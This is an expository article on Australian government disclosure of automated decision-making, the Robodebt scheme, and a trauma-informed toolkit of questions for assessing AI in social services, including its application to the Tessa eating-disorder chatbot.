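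In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published in January 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information, examined how much federal agencies disclose about their automated decision-making (ADM). Staff identified 64 statutes that permit ADM and 23 agencies authorised to use it. In October 2025 they searched each agency's website as a member of the public might.

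Only four agencies clearly disclosed that they used ADM: the tax office, Services Australia, and the veterans' and health departments. Nine more mentioned ADM without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. No agency had published a policy or guidelines on ADM. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, did better than most, with a web page on automation and AI that described three broad types of automation and listed services that might use them. But OAIC found that none of the four made clear how they used ADM in practice.

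The other 19 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because permission to use ADM does not mean that an agency uses it. OAIC did not ask them whether they did. Its staff instead looked for outside evidence, such as media articles and independent reviews. The report says they found signs of undisclosed use at two agencies, though its table marks three. One agency had published a statement that it did not use AI for decisions without human oversight, but its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been true, but readers would not have learned about the fee calculator from it. OAIC therefore wants agencies to disclose every type of ADM they use, including simple calculators, and the decisions they use it for.

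OAIC considers that freedom of information law already requires much of this, because agencies must publish the rules and practices they use in decisions about the public. Its guidelines did not mention ADM until 27 July 2026, when it published a new version with a section on ADM and AI, as OAIC's *ICON alert edition 30* records. The Robodebt royal commission had asked for more. It wanted plain-language explanations on websites of how each automated process works, a clear route to review, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department is still developing a wider legal framework in response.

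Under a separate privacy duty that takes effect on 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies when a program makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that significantly affect people, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. They must also list the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. The duty applies to companies as well as government agencies. In May, Gliddon and Pollock (2026) reported in *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* that OAIC was collecting views for its guidance. A privacy policy covers decisions only in general terms, so someone who receives a debt letter will still have to ask whether a program was involved.

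## Trauma-informed assessment and Sleep's public position on AI

Disclosure can reveal that an agency uses a program, but people who run services also need to know whether the program could hurt their clients. Sleep wrote a set of questions for organisations that use AI or are considering it, together with Henman; Suvradip Maitra, a lawyer who researches the ethics of AI; and Suzanna Fay, a criminologist at the University of Queensland. They based the questions on the principles of trauma-informed practice, a way of running services that recognises trauma and tries not to cause or repeat it.

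### Why trauma matters in dealing with a bureaucracy

In *AI is being used in social services* (2025), Maitra, Sleep and colleagues follow the American Psychological Association in defining trauma as an emotional response to events such as accidents, abuse or the death of a loved one. Between 57 and 75 per cent of Australians experience at least one traumatic event in their lives. A service often cannot tell which of its clients have experienced one, which is a good reason to design it as if any of them might have.

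Trauma can affect how someone deals with officials years or even decades later. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry*, a submission that Sleep co-wrote. A service may exclude a person who reacts by fighting, and a person who shuts down may fail to send an essential document in time. Robodebt could turn a missing reply into a debt, so it was especially dangerous for people who shut down when they receive official letters.

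Sleep explained how this applies to AI in a September 2024 talk, *Introducing a trauma informed assessment tool for evaluators of AI*, at a Melbourne conference for evaluators, who judge whether programmes and services work. Sleep compared two lists of terms. The first came from trauma-informed practice: empowerment and choice, collaboration, trust and transparency, safety, and intersectionality, which here means considering how a person's several identities affect trauma and recovery. The second contained the usual terms of an AI audit: bias, fairness, explainability, trustworthiness and accuracy. Sleep called the trauma-informed terms "needs and strengths based" and the audit terms "deficit based", which in social work describes an assessment that concentrates on what is wrong with a client.

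Weatherall and colleagues cite this talk in their submission and explain why the difference matters. They say that removing bias from a system's data does not necessarily make the system safer, and that people who will become homeless unless they deal with an AI system have no real choice about it, however fair the system is.

Suppose a program compares addresses to find undeclared couples and makes mistakes equally often for every group of claimants. An auditor looking only for bias would pass it. But the program might send a letter to a house where a violent man opens the post, and the letter could reveal what his former partner had told Centrelink.

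The lists overlap more than Sleep's labels suggest, though. Transparency is close to explainability, and a service that gives people false information is not safe. But the trauma-informed list has no term for accuracy, so an evaluator would need both lists. A charity could consult its clients, tell them about the software and let them opt out, and still rely on a program that is often wrong.

Chen, McDonald and Zou had already proposed "trauma-informed computing", which adapts six similar principles to the design of technology, including AI. Sleep and the other three researchers turned such principles into questions for social services.

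### How the researchers built the toolkit

According to ADM+S's *Trauma-informed AI*, the project began as a plan to design a framework for assessing how far an AI's decisions might cause or revive trauma. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, at the University of Notre Dame in the United States, paid for the work from its 2022–23 funding for auditing AI, with additional support from ADM+S.

In *Building a trauma-informed algorithmic assessment toolkit*, Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2024) say that the finished toolkit takes a different approach from the usual risk assessments and audit frameworks. They treat designing and running an AI system as "a reflective, constructive exercise". A small charity with no technical staff may find this easier than an audit, but the results depend on how candid the organisation is and how much it knows about software it may have bought.

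The researchers drew on the principles of trauma-informed care, case studies of harm from AI, and design workshops with service providers. Nickels (2024), in *Novel algorithmic assessment toolkit to guide the development of AI systems*, counts 100 prompt questions, grouped under the five trauma-informed headings from Sleep's talk. The toolkit has three parts, so that organisations can use it in different ways:

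- a short assessment of ten questions
- an assessment organised by domain
- an assessment organised by technology.

Nickels describes the toolkit as co-designed with social service professionals and does not mention service users as designers. This is odd, because one of the toolkit's own questions is whether an organisation designed its AI system with users, and Sleep had criticised inventories of ADM for leaving out the people subject to the decisions. Professionals may know their clients well, but they see an automated system from the position of staff.

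The report on the toolkit dates from 2024. Nickels announced it that May, and CQUniversity added it to its online repository in August. On its web page for the later online version, ADM+S cites the report as 2026, which is either a mistake or the date of a reissue.

### Applying the questions to Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States deployed a chatbot called Tessa to support people with eating disorders. The association took Tessa offline after advocates reported that the chatbot was giving harmful weight-loss advice. Weatherall and colleagues say the dangerous advice followed an update to a more generative kind of AI, which composes its own replies.

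The announcement and the 2025 article include four of the toolkit's questions, which would have helped with Tessa to different degrees. One is "are service users aware that an algorithmic system is used?" People who know they are talking to a chatbot may trust it less, but Tessa would have given the same advice even if the association had answered yes.

Another question is "can the service user choose to interact with a human?" This could matter a great deal to someone the chatbot had upset. To answer it properly, the association would have had to establish whether trained staff were available and how users could reach them. A related question is whether users can opt out of the AI system. If people who refuse the chatbot get no other support, they can opt out only by giving up help. Both options depend on the user noticing that something is wrong, and a person with an eating disorder may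 welcome advice on losing weight.

The most useful of the four questions is probably whether the service designed the system with its users. People who have recovered from an eating disorder would likely recognise weight-loss advice as dangerous, and advocates were the ones who raised the alarm. But if users had helped only with the original Tessa, they would not have seen what the chatbot wrote after the update. The researchers intend the toolkit for every stage from the first idea to evaluation, so the association could have gone through the questions again, provided it knew how much the update had changed.

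Even then, someone would have had to do ordinary software testing on the chatbot, typing in questions that people with eating disorders ask and reading the replies. Trauma-informed questions cannot replace this testing, but they can help a service decide what to test for, because a reply that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to the service's clients.

### What has happened since 2024

Nickels reports that the researchers "successfully piloted" the toolkit on case studies including Tessa, Robodebt and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. All three had already been widely criticised, so the researchers knew what to look for. Finding known faults is weak evidence that a service could use the toolkit's questions to discover unnoticed ones. The researchers would also need to try the toolkit on systems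 that work well, to see whether it raises false alarms. The original plan included cases from domestic and family violence services, the field Sleep knows best, but none of the three that Nickels names comes from it.

By the time of the Melbourne talk, Sleep and colleagues at ADM+S were developing an interactive online version and evaluating it in working organisations. This became TIAKIT, the Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit. *Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit* (Henman, Fay and colleagues, 2025) credits seven people: the original four, Awais Hameed Khan, Dan Tran and Angela Elvery. Khan presented the toolkit at workshops during CHI 2025, a large conference on human-computer interaction in Yokohama (ADM+S, 2025).

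In February 2026 the researchers were still looking for organisations to try the toolkit. The University of Queensland's one-page call for volunteers, *Trauma Informed AI Assessment Toolkit*, invited organisations to assess a current, planned or possible service in which automation plays a key role. They could run the pilot themselves or have the project team lead it, and contributing to the research was optional. Making the contribution optional makes it easier to take part, but organisations that had a bad experience may be less willing to share it, which would make the toolkit look better than it is.

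The next published results came from a design conference in June 2026. *Paper, pixels, and play* compares how three formats of TIAKIT (analogue, digital and a design game) affected people's participation and the way they talked about AI. This is useful because staff who never discuss the questions are unlikely to change anything. But a good discussion may not change the service, and none of the published results shows that service users suffered fewer harms.

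There is some evidence that a different trauma-informed tool improved outcomes. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a US study, describes a simple algorithm that kept caseworkers' judgement at the centre of decisions. Outcomes improved, but the agency had to invest heavily in the arrangements around the tool. That investment might explain much of the improvement, and an organisation that only works through a list of questions may not invest as much. Researchers could test TIAKIT's effects by comparing services that used it before adopting AI with similar services that did not, to see which received more complaints or had more decisions overturned.

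### Sleep's statements on AI

Sleep's clearest personal statement about AI comes from the April 2024 interview with Chapman. Sleep said that people often do not know when an official has used AI in a decision about them, and that "transparency about how government officials make decisions is essential for our democracy". They added that the way governments use these technologies can disproportionately harm people in vulnerable situations, including those facing domestic violence, and said this had happened with Robodebt. The claim about Robodebt is plausible, since someone who has fled a violent home may well have left old payslips behind, but Sleep gave no figures in the interview.

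The February 2025 article by Maitra, Sleep, Henman and Fay discusses more fully what services should do. It opens with a child protection worker in Victoria who used ChatGPT to draft documents. ChatGPT described a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy", and the state's information commissioner banned generative AI in child protection. The article then gives examples of harm from chatbots, recommender systems, recognition systems such as face matching, and systems that predict risk. A homeless shelter in Canada, for instance, stopped using facial recognition partly because people who are intoxicated or mentally unwell cannot easily give informed consent.

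They still conclude, "Social services do not have to avoid AI altogether." They accept that AI might reduce backlogs and paperwork, and ask providers to evaluate a system before using it and keep monitoring it afterwards. The article is about tools that services already use, and does not discuss more advanced AI or its long-term risks.

The October 2024 submission to parliament goes further on regulation. Its nine authors are Kimberlee Weatherall, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, Gerard Goggin, Jake Goldenfein, Henman, Rita Matulionyte, Christine Parker, Sleep and Georgia van Toorn. They support mandatory rules on matters such as risk management, testing and transparency, and want a central body with power to impose and monitor them across the federal government. They also warn that many systems could already run without the person who now makes the final decision, so an agency could remove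 that person without buying new software, and the public might never notice.

Weatherall and colleagues caution that not every author necessarily agrees with every point, so the submission is weaker evidence of Sleep's own opinions than the interview. Its passage on trauma is more reliable evidence because it closely follows Sleep's Melbourne talk. Weatherall and colleagues also complain that governments have issued too many AI frameworks, many of them optional or weak. That complaint is a difficulty for the toolkit, because TIAKIT is another voluntary set of questions.

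Sleep also contributed to ADM+S's 2023 submission to the Robodebt royal commission. The University of Queensland staff page *Dr Awais Hameed Khan* lists Sleep as one of the submission's twelve authors, along with Henman, Khan and Terry Carney.

### How well Robodebt supports the argument

Robodebt appears in Sleep's interview, in the Melbourne talk and among the toolkit's test cases. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that it used no AI, but argue that the line between AI and other automation is unclear, and that governments should regulate what an agency does, whatever technology it uses. Their example is the software that sorts Australian jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment. The original used standard statistics, and they understand that its replacement uses machine learning. Jobseekers could not see how either one reached its result, which is a good reason to apply the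 same legal duties to both. The technology matters more when looking for a fault, because the error in Robodebt's averaging was visible in the formula, while people found Tessa's by reading what it wrote.

A more serious objection is that nobody needed a theory of trauma to see what was wrong with Robodebt. Comparing averaged income with payslips for a few hundred people with irregular earnings would have exposed the false debts, and a legal review would have shown that there was no lawful authority for them. Rowan McRae of Victoria Legal Aid, which challenged the scheme in court, told the royal commission that its lawyers "very quickly formed the view that the scheme was unlawful".

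But those checks would have missed some of the harm. Just before Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, and the royal commission found that it unfairly made people feel like criminals. Even if every debt had been correct and lawful, people would still have received an automated demand about money they had spent years earlier, and would have had to search for old records to challenge it. An auditor checking the calculation would have had no reason to object, but someone working through questions about safety and choice might have asked what happened to people too frightened to open the letter.

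Most of the people who spoke publicly had suffered both this treatment and false debts, so it is hard to say how much of the distress came from each. Robodebt therefore supports adding trauma-informed questions to the usual checks, but gives no reason to drop checks on accuracy and legality.

It is also doubtful that the toolkit would have stopped the scheme. Officials who went ahead despite their own lawyers' warnings could have ignored a voluntary list of questions even more easily. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney has a similar worry about the legal reforms that followed, expecting them to protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of harm from automation in human services.
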